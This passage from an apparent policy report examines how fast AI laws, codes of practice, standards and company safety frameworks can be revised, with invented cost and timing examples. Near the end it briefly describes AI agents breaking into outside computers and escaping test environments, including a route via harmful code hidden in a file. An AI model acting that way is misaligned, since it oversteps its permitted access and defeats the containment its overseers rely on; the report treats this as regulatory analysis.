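The same speed makes ordinary delays in changing the law matter more. NHTSA took 40 months to turn its headlamp proposal into a final rule, well under the life of a typical car design. An AI developer releasing twelve models a year would put out about 40 while waiting that long for a rule change.

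## How quickly AI codes and laws can be revised

An outdated AI requirement can last for weeks or for years, depending on which document contains it. A developer can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. Changing an article of the AI Act takes a proposal from the European Commission and the agreement of both the European Parliament and the national governments in the Council. Separate procedures apply to the Act's thresholds and annexes, to technical standards, and to the Code of Practice.

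| Document | Who can change it | How long it has taken |
|---|---|---|
| Articles of the AI Act | Parliament and Council, on a Commission proposal | About 8 months for the 2026 amendment |
| Thresholds and some annexes | Commission, unless Parliament or Council objects | Usually 3 to 6 months for objections alone; the compute threshold has not changed yet |
| Technical standards | European standards bodies, at the Commission's request | 41 months from the request to the first standard |
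| Code of Practice | Experts convened by the Commission's AI Office, then the companies that sign | Just over 9 months to write; no revision yet |
| A company's safety framework | The company | Days, if it wants; OpenAI replaced its first one after 16 months |

The standards have been slower to change than the articles, although in theory the articles should be the slowest to change and the company frameworks the fastest.

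### An amendment to the Act in eight months

The AI Act took more than three years to pass, from April 2021 to the summer of 2024. Its first major amendment, the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, passed much faster. The Commission proposed it on November 19, 2025, and Parliament approved it on June 16, 2026, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved it on June 29. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the final text, took effect on July 27, six days before many of the duties it postponed would have begun.

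| Subject | Original rule | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems in areas such as hiring and credit | Duties from August 2026 | Duties from December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | Duties from August 2027 | Duties from August 2028 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | From August 2026 | From December 2026 |
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
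| Sexual images of real people without consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | Ban on systems that generate them, from December 2026 |

The change to staff training is the most relevant to lock-in because it shows that the EU can fairly quickly relax an AI requirement that is already in force. The training duty had applied since February 2025, and legislators loosened it within 18 months, after companies told them that a strict duty did not suit every kind of business.

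The new ban shows that legislators can also add a rule quickly when AI creates a new harm. A developer whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the recitals (the explanatory notes at the start of an EU law), what counts as adequate depends on the state of the art, so legislators don't have to amend the ban each time a better filter appears.

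The amendment is weaker evidence about whether AI rules become hard to change. It mostly delayed duties that companies did not yet have to meet, and it did not change when the duties for general-purpose models start. Few governments have copied the AI Act closely, so the amendment's speed can't show how long the EU would take to revise a widely copied AI law. Legislators also had a deadline, which they will not have when a rule slowly becomes useless.

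One provision could keep old designs on the market. A high-risk system lawfully put on sale before the new dates is exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. This gives companies a reason to put off significant design changes, including those that would make a system safer.

### Thresholds and technical standards

The European Commission can change some numbers and lists in the Act, including the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, through a delegated act. Under *Article 97*, it consults experts from each member state, adopts the change and notifies Parliament and the Council. They have three months to object, and either can extend the period by another three. If both say early that they won't object, the change takes effect sooner. They can also revoke the Commission's power at any time.

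The Commission has had this power since August 2024 and has not changed the threshold. In July 2025, the experts who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked it to consider a change. In their statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they said they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years.

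If the Commission raised the threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, companies could drop the extra duties for models between the old and new thresholds almost at once, in every market. California and New York don't apply their fuller duties to those models, so no other regulator on this list would still require them. This would be faster than the end of the abnormal toxicity test, which countries dropped one after another. But California, New York and Illinois all have a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent danger to life, so a company with one worldwide procedure would have to keep that deadline until all three states had dropped it.

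Technical standards have been the slowest part of the system. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems. They missed the first deadline in April 2025 and a second in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Legislators cited the delay as one reason for amending the law to postpone the high-risk duties.

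The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. If it does, companies may prefer them to the Code, because following an official European standard gives a company a "presumption of conformity", which the Code does not. This means regulators must assume the company complies unless they can show otherwise. A testing method could then move from the Code, which took nine months to write, into a standard that might take several years to replace. European standards bodies also work closely with international ones, so other countries might adopt the same method and have to agree on its replacement.

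### How experts wrote the Code

The AI Office began drafting the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice with a meeting of companies, academics and civil society groups on September 30, 2024, according to the law firm Freshfields. Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Hill, 2025) puts the number of participants at nearly 1,000.

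The experts writing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI published three drafts before the final version. The third was due in mid-February 2025 but appeared on March 11, and industry groups still objected to its rules on copyright, transparency and outside risk assessments, according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 56* gives May 2 as the law's deadline for the final text. Andrews reported in *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* that the code came out on July 10, ten weeks late and about three weeks before the law's duties began.

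A revision could be quicker, because the experts would start from an existing text and most participants would know the arguments. But it could reopen the disputes over copyright and outside assessment. Companies that have built their procedures around the 2025 text might defend it, as chemical producers did with REACH, although a risk-management process costs much less to change than a factory.

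### How the Code can change

The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027. It can propose a formal update sooner if the technology or the risks change. After an update, it invites the companies that signed the old text to sign the new one. Companies can withdraw at any time.

So the AI Office can't impose a new version on a company that prefers the old one. That company would presumably have to show its compliance with the Act another way. The Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how their own measures meet the law, for instance by comparing them one by one with the Code's measures. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information. These consequences give companies a reason to sign an update and make the Code a benchmark even for those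 that never signed, such as Meta.

To speed up revisions, the safety chapter's drafters asked for regular reviews, for example every two years, that need not be as thorough as the original nine months of work. They also wanted continuing guidance between reviews and, in very rare cases, emergency updates that could take effect immediately. The Commission has adopted the two-year cycle and can issue guidance, but an emergency update can't take effect immediately for everyone if each company must sign it first.

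Before the 2026 amendment, the Commission could have approved a code through an implementing act, a binding decision on how to apply a law, and made it valid across the EU. Legislators removed that power because the codes have only limited legal effect. The change keeps the Code easy for companies to leave, but it also removes one way to move them all to a revised text. Article 56 still lets the Commission write common rules if the AI Office finds a code inadequate. It is debatable whether the Commission could use that provision for a code that was adequate in 2025 but has since become outdated.

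The Code's 2025 text was still in use in December 2026, and the Commission has announced no revision, but officials have clarified the text in other ways. Companies that signed the Code meet in a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. At its fourth meeting, on July 17, 2026, the taskforce discussed how information about models already in use could improve risk assessments, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*. In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal analysis of who within a company should be responsible for managing risk. The analysis includes a detailed checklist for a measure that the Code states only in general terms.

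Guidance of this kind can keep a general duty up to date without an amendment. But a checklist can also become outdated, and companies may treat it as binding because they don't want to explain to a regulator why they departed from it.

### What the American states can update

State legislatures have moved quickly on AI so far. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed its replacement, SB 53, a year later. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December.

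SB 53 leaves most of the updating to companies. A large developer must review its safety framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". These are only recommendations, so the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold stays in place until the legislature votes to change it.

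The RAISE Act also relies on frameworks that companies keep up to date. An office in New York's Department of Financial Services oversees the law and can issue regulations that adjust some details without a new statute, but those regulations could not repeal a duty that the legislature wrote into the law.

SB 53 lets developers follow federal rules in place of the state's only for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rules then complies with California's reporting rules to the extent that it meets the federal ones. If the federal rules later become weaker than California's, the office must withdraw the designation. This protects California against weaker federal rules, but it also means that if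 a federal agency dropped a useless reporting duty, developers would still have to meet it until California dropped it too.

Congress could override all the state AI laws at once. According to CSIS, the White House's March 2026 recommendations call for a national law that would override both existing and future ones. A company would then have to wait for one American legislature to act, instead of three, before dropping a useless duty. But no state could fix an outdated federal rule for its own residents, or test an alternative that Congress might later adopt. In 2025, Congress rejected one form of federal override when it dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

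### OpenAI's request to California

In August 2025, while California's legislature was still working on SB 53, OpenAI asked the state for a much broader recognition clause. The company's head of global affairs made the request in a letter to Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). Lehane proposed that the state treat a developer as compliant with its requirements if the developer either signed "a parallel regulatory framework" such as the EU's Code or entered a safety agreement with a federal agency.

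Lehane argued that this would avoid duplicate and inconsistent rules, and that national bodies can run tests that a state can't, including those that need sensitive information and national security expertise. OpenAI (2025) also warned about old rules in its public summary of the letter, comparing a badly designed AI law to California's 1970 Environmental Quality Act, which it said had made housing much harder to build because people did not understand its wider effects well.

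The proposal would clearly shorten lock-in. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the EU, California, New York and Illinois each take two years on average to drop a useless duty, and act independently. Companies following the strictest rule would wait about 4.2 years on average for the last of the four to drop it. If California automatically accepted whatever the EU's Code required, companies would wait only for the EU, New York and Illinois, or about 3.7 years on average. If all three states did so, the duty would end when the EU dropped it, after two years on average.

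These savings depend on how the state words the clause. If the clause refers to the Code "as amended", each new version counts from the day it replaces the old one. A clause that refers to the text of July 10, 2025 stays tied to that text even if the EU later revises the Code.

| What happens in Brussels | Clause that follows the Code as amended | Clause fixed to the July 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
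| The EU drops a useless test | Companies can drop it in California too | Companies that rely on the clause must keep it |
| The EU weakens a useful duty | California's protection weakens without a vote | California's protection stays the same |
| The EU abolishes the Code | The clause no longer has any effect | The old text may survive in California |

A clause that let companies comply by following a fixed version of the European text would do less damage than a duty to follow that version, because companies could always comply with California's own rules instead. But if California's rules came to cost more to follow, companies would have a reason to keep following the European version after Europe had abandoned it.

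Lehane did not say which kind of clause he wanted. This matters in California, where courts generally read a reference to a specific law as meaning the version that existed when the legislature wrote the reference. In *Palermo v. Stockton Theatres* (1948), the state's Supreme Court held that the terms of a treaty with Japan remained part of a California statute that referred to it, even though the United States had since ended the treaty. A court might treat a voluntary code differently, and legislators can avoid the question by writing "as amended". But they may hesitate to do so because it would let a foreign regulator change the effect of California law.

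OpenAI's proposal also treated a company as compliant if it had signed the Code, whether or not it followed it. The Commission gives companies some time after signing to implement everything, and it invites them to sign each update separately. A company that signed in 2025 and ignored every later version could still claim that it had signed. The proposal's alternative to signing, an agreement to share models for federal testing, was looser still because such an agreement doesn't cover whistleblowers or incident reports. By mid-2026, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had all agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release, which might have exempted all five from California's separate requirements under the proposal.

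California did not adopt the proposal. SB 53's clause on federal reporting rules requires a developer to meet the standard, but a state office must approve the standard first. This approval step is slower than an automatic reference but faster than a new law, and it works much like an EU adequacy decision on data protection.

### Replacing a required test

Suppose a developer has always checked new models with a written exam on making dangerous pathogens. Every new model now gets nearly full marks, so the exam no longer distinguishes a moderately dangerous model from a very dangerous one. The developer wants to replace it with a controlled trial in which volunteers attempt laboratory tasks, some with the model's help and some without.

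Under the rules in force in December 2026, no legislature has to act. The Code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art, and it lists question-and-answer sets and trials of human performance only as examples. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require developers to assess catastrophic risks, and leave the choice of test to them. The developer would need to take these steps:

1. Rewrite its safety framework, with a version number and a log explaining the change. OpenAI would have to check two documents, its Preparedness Framework and the newer framework that covers both California's law and the Code.
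2. Give the AI Office the full text within five business days of confirming it.
3. Publish the change and the reasons for it in California within 30 days, and update the version it publishes for New York and Illinois.
4. Redefine its risk levels if it had expressed them as exam scores. The Code requires these levels to be measurable, so the developer can't simply delete the number.
5. Describe the new evaluation in the report on its next model, which the AI Office receives before release.

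It would also have to satisfy the independent auditor that Illinois requires and correct any public explanation of its practices, such as the one OpenAI published in July 2026 (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The paperwork might take a few weeks, but designing the trial and recruiting volunteers would probably take longer.

The same replacement would take much longer if an official text named the exam.

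| Where the exam is a named requirement | Who has to change it | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the developer's framework | The developer | Weeks |
| In the Code | The AI Office, its experts and each company that signed | About 1¾ years on average |
| In the Code and three state laws | The same, plus three legislatures | About 4 years on average |

The second estimate assumes that the exam becomes outdated at a random point in the two-year review cycle, so the next review starts a year later on average. It also assumes that the revision takes nine months, as the original did. An early review would shorten this estimate. The third estimate uses the invented two-year averages from the previous example. If the states followed the EU's lead, they would probably finish sooner.

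In the slower cases, a developer could run the exam and the trial side by side, as vaccine makers did with old and new tests. This would waste little money, because an automated exam is cheap to run once written. The larger danger is that a regulator or the public keeps treating a good exam result as reassuring. The developer might also defend the outdated exam to avoid paying for the much more expensive trial, even if no other government had copied the exam.

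Auditors could keep the exam in use even if no law names it. An auditor has to judge whether a developer followed its framework, and a test with a numerical score is easier to check than a trial whose results need interpretation. If the same few firms audit every large developer, their checklists could spread a method through the industry. A company that wanted to change the method would then have to persuade its auditor. Auditors don't answer to a legislature, but they also have no fixed date for reconsidering a checklist.

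### Frameworks that companies write themselves

All four sets of rules require developers to write a safety framework, keep it up to date and follow it. This avoids much of the lock-in that affected vaccine testing, because a company can change its framework once and satisfy all four, provided the new version still meets their general standards. A jurisdiction that copies this duty requires developers to have a method without prescribing a particular one.

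A company can update its framework to use a better test, but it can't change the requirements that legislators wrote into the law, such as the compute threshold that determines which models need testing, the deadline for reporting an incident or Illinois's requirement for a yearly audit. How long an outdated requirement of this kind lasts still depends on the number of regulators and how quickly each one acts.

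A company that can improve its framework in a week can weaken it just as quickly. Some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company relax its precautions if a competitor releases a dangerous model without similar precautions. OpenAI added such a clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. The reasoning is that one company's caution protects the public less when people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But if several companies have such clauses, one careless release could lead all of them to lower their standards in turn. CADE reported that at the July 2026 taskforce meeting, the AI Office told companies to use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards.

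Requiring developers to follow their own frameworks can also discourage detail. California can fine a large developer for breaking its published commitments. A developer that promises a specific exam therefore risks a fine if it later skips the exam, a risk it can avoid by promising only "appropriate testing". Vague frameworks rarely need revising, but regulators and the public learn little from them about what the company does.

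Finally, the Code's requirement to match the state of the art links each company's framework to what the others do. When one developer finds a better method, the others may have to adopt it. But the requirement can also slow improvement when every developer uses the same outdated exam. The first to drop it has to convince the AI Office that the replacement is at least as good, and can no longer compare its results with everyone else's. Each company may therefore wait for another to move first, which Farrell and Saloner called "excess inertia" among users of an obsolete standard. Legislatures could not end the practice by repealing a law, because they never required the exam.

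The AI Office could break such a deadlock without any amendment by publishing guidance that the old exam is no longer state of the art, but it would first have to notice the problem. When the Code's safety drafters finished their work, they warned that it was "nobody's job" at the office to follow developments at the frontier of AI, and they recommended a foresight unit and a safety team of 100 people. Uuk reported that in November 2026 the office presented a review of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. If repeated regularly, such a review could show officials which tests no longer work long before the Code's two-yearly review.

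## Whether slow revision is a fault, and what the alternatives cost

A legislature that takes years to drop a useless AI duty wastes money and effort. But whatever slows it down also makes it harder to drop a duty that still protects people, and legislators can't always tell which duties are useless. The fourth premise holds only if slow revision does more harm than a quicker procedure or the lack of a common baseline would.

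Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law contains ten duties and that three have become useless, each costing developers €2 million a year. A slow procedure removes those three four years later than a quick one would, which wastes €24 million. Each of the other seven has a net benefit of €20 million a year. If the quick procedure also led legislators to drop one of those seven by mistake, and they took four years to restore it, the public would lose €80 million. The quick procedure is then worth having only if the chance of that mistake is below 30% (24 ÷ 80).

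Slow revision looks worse when a requirement has become too weak, because the delay leaves people unprotected unless developers volunteer to do more. Most of the outdated AI requirements found so far have become too weak.

### What an outdated duty costs

A useless requirement can spread to new technologies as well as to new countries. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), gives an example from Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University. When engineers understood metal casting poorly, regulators required manufacturers to use extra metal in cast parts. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement remains. Morgan warned that a similar rule for 3-D-printed metal parts would cancel many of the benefits of printing them.

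The main burden on AI developers may be lost staff time. Few people can design a good test for biological or cyber risks, and a developer can't quickly hire more of them. If a safety team of 40 spent a fifth of its time assessing models no longer considered dangerous, it would lose the equivalent of eight full-time researchers. There is little public evidence on how safety teams divide their time, so the actual loss could be much smaller.

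Newcomers face a different problem, because they must pay costs that established companies have already paid. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* makes the fullest case on this point. It comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a pro-innovation think tank in Washington that generally opposes EU-style digital rules. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists donors of more than $10,000, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. EU digital rules apply to most of these companies.

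*Europe Writes the Rules and the World Pays the Price*, Bhatti's commentary for ITIF's Center for Data Innovation, argues that poorer countries copy EU rules to keep access to the European market, although they had no say in writing them and have fewer resources to apply them. It gives the example of Kenya, where businesses of all sizes must register under a GDPR-style law and pay renewal fees every two years. A similar law in Brazil created demand for privacy technology, but by ITIF's count 17 Western companies were selling it there in 2021, compared with four Brazilian ones.

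Some of ITIF's figures don't support its argument. It cites a study that found South Africa's output fell by 9.1% between 2013 and 2018 because of restrictions on data flows, but the GDPR didn't apply until May 2018. The argument about newcomers is also weaker for frontier AI than for data protection, because compliance costs little compared with training a frontier model.

ITIF's more important argument for lock-in is that the EU has little incentive to reform its digital rules, because much of the cost falls on companies elsewhere. The Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* (2025) reports that Meta earns 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%. If they spread the cost of a worldwide duty in proportion to revenue, customers outside Europe would pay more than three-quarters of it, and those customers can't vote in European elections.

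In this way, adoption abroad can slow revision even if no foreign government or company objects. However, the EU has started to loosen its digital rules, most recently through the Digital Omnibus, because European businesses complained about their own costs. People outside Europe also receive most of the benefit if the duty makes a shared model safer.

### What a stable duty protects

Companies and regulators can both prefer an imperfect rule to one that keeps changing. At the IRGC conference, Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) said companies worry that flexible rules will only become stricter, while regulators worry that flexibility will encourage demands for deregulation. *Planned adaptation in risk regulation* (McCray, Oye and Petersen, 2010) suggests that campaign groups have a further reason for caution, because they may expect to be at a disadvantage against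 companies each time a rule is reopened.

A company that would save millions from a repeal can afford to argue for it at every review, while each member of the public has only a little to lose. If a useful duty had a 90% chance of surviving each review, and legislators never restored it after dropping it, its chance of remaining in force would fall by a tenth with every review.

| Time between reviews | Reviews in ten years | Chance that the duty survives all of them |
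|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1 | 90% |
| 2 years | 5 | 59% |
| 1 year | 10 | 35% |

Frequent reviews are less dangerous if they often strengthen duties too, or if a review can recommend changes but can't repeal anything by itself.

Stability also affects how much companies invest in safety. Suppose a developer is required to contain its models, and a secure testing facility that costs €30 million would cut its compliance costs by €6 million a year. If the requirement has a 10% chance of repeal each year, then on average it will last ten years and the facility will save €60 million, so the developer builds it. If the chance is 25%, then on average the requirement will last four years and the facility will save only €24 million, so the developer doesn't build it.

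*Brussels power, not Brussels overreach*, a commentary from the Spanish think tank Elcano Royal Institute, describes this problem in the EU's corporate sustainability rules. In February 2025, the Commission proposed to delay and narrow those rules without publishing an impact assessment, and Elcano argues that the result was "prolonging uncertainty that freezes investment". But investment depends more on a stable goal than on a stable method. The testing facility keeps its value even if regulators change how they inspect it, as long as developers still have to contain their models.

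#### The defence of EU rules abroad

Zach Meyers argues in the Centre for European Reform's paper that foreign governments tend to copy EU laws because the laws are good. EU drafters have already had to satisfy member states with different legal systems, priorities and levels of development, so copying an EU law may serve a country better than writing its own. Congress has also offered few American alternatives to copy. Elcano similarly argues that companies follow EU rules when those rules are coherent, predictable and proportionate.

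Neither defence covers every EU rule. Meyers writes that the EU has passed more than a hundred digital laws in recent years, often too quickly to consider how they overlap, and that overconfident legislators are the main threat to the EU's influence. Elcano calls for staged reviews and "repair clauses" that let legislators adjust a law as circumstances change.

ITIF and the defenders disagree most about whether governments copy EU law freely. ITIF has a good case that they don't in data protection, since a country without an adequacy decision faces obstacles to receiving European data. The AI Act has no equivalent system, and ITIF reports that India and South Africa chose not to follow it, while Peru passed a similar law and Brazil's Senate approved one. If copying remains a choice, fewer governments will have the same outdated duty to repeal, and the last of them will repeal it sooner.

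### Learning from different rules

If every government has the same rule, nobody can see how a different rule would have worked. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) compares the Brussels Effect with "experimentalist governance", a theory from Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin. Under this theory, governments share a broad goal, such as safe AI, but don't know the best way to reach it. Each tries its own rules, watches what happens elsewhere, and copies what works in similar conditions. Their rules may converge over time, but no single government sets them.

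Crum treats the two theories as points on a spectrum and expects AI regulation to be closer to experimentalist governance. He gives three main reasons. First, the dangers of AI are too uncertain for any government to know the right rule yet. Second, customers can replace one AI model with another more easily than they can leave a social network, so he expects more suppliers and more variation between markets. Third, the AI Act mostly prescribes procedures, leaves many standards for later, and has national authorities supervise high-risk systems while a central body supervises general-purpose models. Crum doubts that other governments would copy such an open-ended law in full.

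His point about the market, like Engler's, is more convincing for hiring software than for frontier models. Governments can learn from different rules only if the rules lead companies to act differently. Illinois requires a yearly independent audit and California doesn't, but if a developer has one worldwide safety process, the Illinois audit also covers the process behind the models Californians use. Nobody can then compare audited models with unaudited ones to find out whether the audit helps. Worldwide adoption can therefore make it hard to tell that a requirement has become useless.

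Regulators could instead compare developers that use different methods, but there are few developers to compare. Suppose three developers adopt a new way to contain models during tests and three keep the old one, which carries a 20% yearly risk of a serious incident for each developer. If the new method halves the risk, the first group will have 0.3 incidents a year on average and the second 0.6. Regulators would need many years to tell that difference from chance. Reports of near misses would provide more data, if the regulators shared them. The IRGC report stresses that variety helps only if some institution monitors the results.

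### Separate rules and mutual recognition

Governments have at least four alternatives to a common baseline that changes slowly.

| Alternative | What it gains | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Separate national rules | Each government can try its own approach and correct it alone | Duplicate costs, and a longer combined list of duties |
| Mutual recognition | Companies can drop a useless duty once one recognised regulator does | Companies can drop a useful duty just as early |
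| Sunset clauses | Legislators must decide by a set date | A deadlocked legislature lets useful duties expire |
| Scheduled review with triggers | New evidence reaches regulators while the duty stays in force | Regulators miss the dates or ignore the findings |

Separate national rules do little to prevent lock-in if companies still use one version everywhere, because that version must meet every country's requirements. Separate rules can also do a small market more harm than good. After Brexit, the UK created its own product safety mark to replace the EU's CE mark. Meyers reports that many companies had no interest in a separate assessment for such a small market, and that the UK had to keep accepting the CE mark for most products.

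Under mutual recognition, each government accepts compliance with another's rules as compliance with its own. In the earlier calculation with five independent regulators, companies waited about 11.4 years on average for the last regulator to drop a useless duty. If each of the five accepted the others' rules, companies would wait only for the first repeal, which comes after one year on average. But a useful duty would also last only until one regulator dropped it.

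An equivalence test reduces that danger because a government can stop recognising a regulator whose rules have become too weak. Elcano supports mutual recognition of equivalent safeguards between allies but opposes automatically matching American technology-security rules, which it says would make Europe dependent on US domestic politics.

ITIF prefers looser cooperation, like the Cross-Border Privacy Rules, a voluntary scheme open to companies in nine Asia-Pacific and American economies, including Japan and the United States. It argues that such schemes let each country keep its own privacy law while data moves between them. ITIF bases its case on the scheme's design and doesn't measure how well the scheme protects people's data. A voluntary scheme would also do little to constrain an AI developer that chose not to join.

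### Sunset clauses in practice

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless legislators renew it. Supporters of an outdated duty then have to win a vote to keep it, so its opponents no longer need to win one to remove it. Bar-Siman-Tov (2018), in *Temporary legislation, better regulation, and experimentalist governance*, observed that there had been much theory about such clauses but few empirical studies.

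Australia has one of the more successful systems. Many of the detailed rules made by its ministers and agencies expire automatically after ten years. The Federal Register of Legislation's *Lists of Sunsetting Legislative Instruments* explains that the attorney-general must give Parliament a list of expiring rules up to 18 months in advance. This gives officials time to decide which rules to replace. The Attorney-General's Department's *Report* on a review in 2021 and 2022 found that the law containing this system remained fit for purpose, although the review covered the whole law, not just the expiry dates.

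Australia also exempts some rules from expiry, including those where an end date would undermine commercial certainty, according to an explanation of the original bill on the legal database AustLII. These exemptions protect investment, but they could also cover the rules that companies have the strongest reasons to defend.

Cicero Institute's *New Research* makes a larger claim for Tennessee, where new administrative rules expire within a year unless the legislature renews them. The institute's study compared Tennessee with a weighted combination of other states and estimates that the system, which began in 1991, raised the state's output per person by about $3,000. Results for New Hampshire and Utah were inconclusive. But a state's economy changes for many reasons, and output doesn't show whether legislators dropped useless rules or useful ones.

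The end of an American chemical security programme shows how a sunset clause can fail. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required high-risk facilities to protect dangerous chemicals from terrorists. Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on July 28, 2023, according to the *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) Authorization Inspections Fact Sheet* from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). After that, CISA could no longer inspect facilities or make them follow their security plans.

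CISA also stopped checking employees against the government's terrorist database. It had been checking about 9,000 names a month, so it estimated that facilities had to decide on access for about 36,000 unchecked people in the first four months. CISA wanted its programme back and had a reason to emphasise the danger, but companies could not easily replace these checks. Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* notes that they could still check credit records, for example, but not the database. Voluntary efforts can't replace a duty that depends on information only the government has, and the same would be true of some AI tests that use classified material.

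Renewal can also become routine. Many American states adopted sunset laws for their agencies in the 1970s, but several had repealed or softened them by the 1990s, according to the Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*. The early reviews probably removed the least useful agencies, and the others learned how to pass them. The EU's exemptions from its limits on hazardous substances in electronics have also remained in force past their expiry dates.

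An expiry date sometimes fails to end a measure or settle the argument about it. The EU has a temporary exemption from its ePrivacy Directive that lets online platforms scan messages for child sexual abuse material. Telecompaper's *EU reinstates ePrivacy derogation to allow online checks* reports that the EU agreed to bring the exemption back until April 8, 2028, while legislators negotiate a permanent law.

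A sunset clause in one jurisdiction would do little to release AI developers from a useless duty that other regulators still required.

### Reviews on a schedule or after an accident

A scheduled review keeps the duty in force while officials reconsider it. McCray and colleagues examined 32 American review initiatives, mostly in health, safety and the environment. They found only five cases of what they called "planned adaptation", in which the government commits in advance to reconsider a rule and also gathers new evidence for the decision.

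Many of the others existed mainly on paper. Agencies had promised six review cycles that the researchers couldn't confirm had ever happened. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had studied the effects of its old rules, but its staff knew of no case in which it had used those studies to change a rule. Bennear and Wiener argue in *Institutional Roles and Goals for Retrospective Regulatory Analysis* (2021) that although every president since the 1970s has called for reviews of existing rules, progress has been slow, partly because the institutions in charge don't suit the goals.

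The air pollution programme is the best example of a fixed schedule. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to review its health standards for six pollutants every five years. EPA scientists summarise the new research, outside experts check the summary, and other officials then decide whether to change the standard. Reviews have led the EPA to tighten some standards and relax others. As research showed that small particles did the most harm, the agency went from measuring all airborne particles together to measuring only those smaller than 10 micrometres, and later those smaller than 2.5.

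The EPA often missed the five-year deadline, and it began several reviews only after lawsuits. A deadline that outsiders can enforce in court is therefore more useful than a promise to review. The schedule also encouraged research, because scientists and their funders knew the EPA would need the results.

In aviation, accidents and near misses trigger reviews instead. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates every civil aviation accident and also studies near misses. When McCray and colleagues wrote, it had made more than 10,000 safety recommendations across all forms of transport, and the responsible authorities had adopted over 80% of them. The NTSB doesn't write the aviation rules, so its investigators have no past decisions of their own to defend. All five successful programmes separated the people who assess the evidence from those who change the rule.

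AI regulators could use both methods. The EU plans to review its Code at least every two years. A law could also require an early review when, for example, every new frontier model scores above 95% on a required test, or when a model escapes from a test environment. Someone other than the developer would need to check the scores, because a company that wanted to avoid a review might report a lower score. An independent body like the NTSB could investigate escapes and publish its findings, while legislators and regulators decided what to change.

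### One duty written three ways

The wording of a duty affects how often it needs revising. Suppose a legislature wants to stop AI agents from breaking into outside computers during tests, as several did in 2026. It could prescribe a method, require an outcome, or make each developer write its own plan.

| Wording | How it ages | How easily it weakens | How well a regulator can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
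| Fixed method: developers may test agents only on computers with no internet connection | Quickly | Slowly, since legislators have to amend it in public | Easily, by inspecting the connections |
| Required outcome: no agent may enter an outside computer without permission | Slowly | Quietly, if the regulator interprets it generously | Mostly after a break-in |
| Company plan: developers must write, publish and follow a containment plan | Slowly, if the developer keeps it current | Quickly, since the developer can rewrite it | Well for specific promises, badly for vague ones |

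The fixed method would have prevented some of the 2026 incidents, and an inspector with little knowledge of AI could check it. But developers need to know how agents behave on the internet, where customers will use them, and a complete ban could stop developers from testing this before release. The ban could also become too weak if an agent escaped by another route, such as hiding harmful code in a file that an employee later opened on a connected computer.

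The required outcome covers that route without an amendment. According to the IRGC report, British traffic law similarly includes a general standard of due care for cyclists, which courts can interpret differently as traffic and technology change. But a regulator learns little from a year without accidents. If six careful developers each have a 2% yearly chance of a seriously harmful escape, the chance that none of them has one in a given year is about 89%. If all six were careless and twice as likely to have an escape, the chance would still be about 78%. A developer that expects a fine for every escape also has less reason to look for escapes that nobody else has noticed.

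The company plan lets developers try different methods, so regulators can compare them. But developers can loosen their plans quickly or keep them vague, as they can with today's safety frameworks. A regulator can limit this by setting a minimum that every plan must meet, but must then keep that minimum up to date.

Meyers favours having the law state the outcome and industry help to write detailed technical standards. He thinks the AI Act may do this well. Standards bodies usually decide by consensus, which is slow but produces rules that companies can follow. He also notes that 81% of the standards from the European body CENELEC are identical to global ones, so a method could become hard to change even if the law doesn't specify it.

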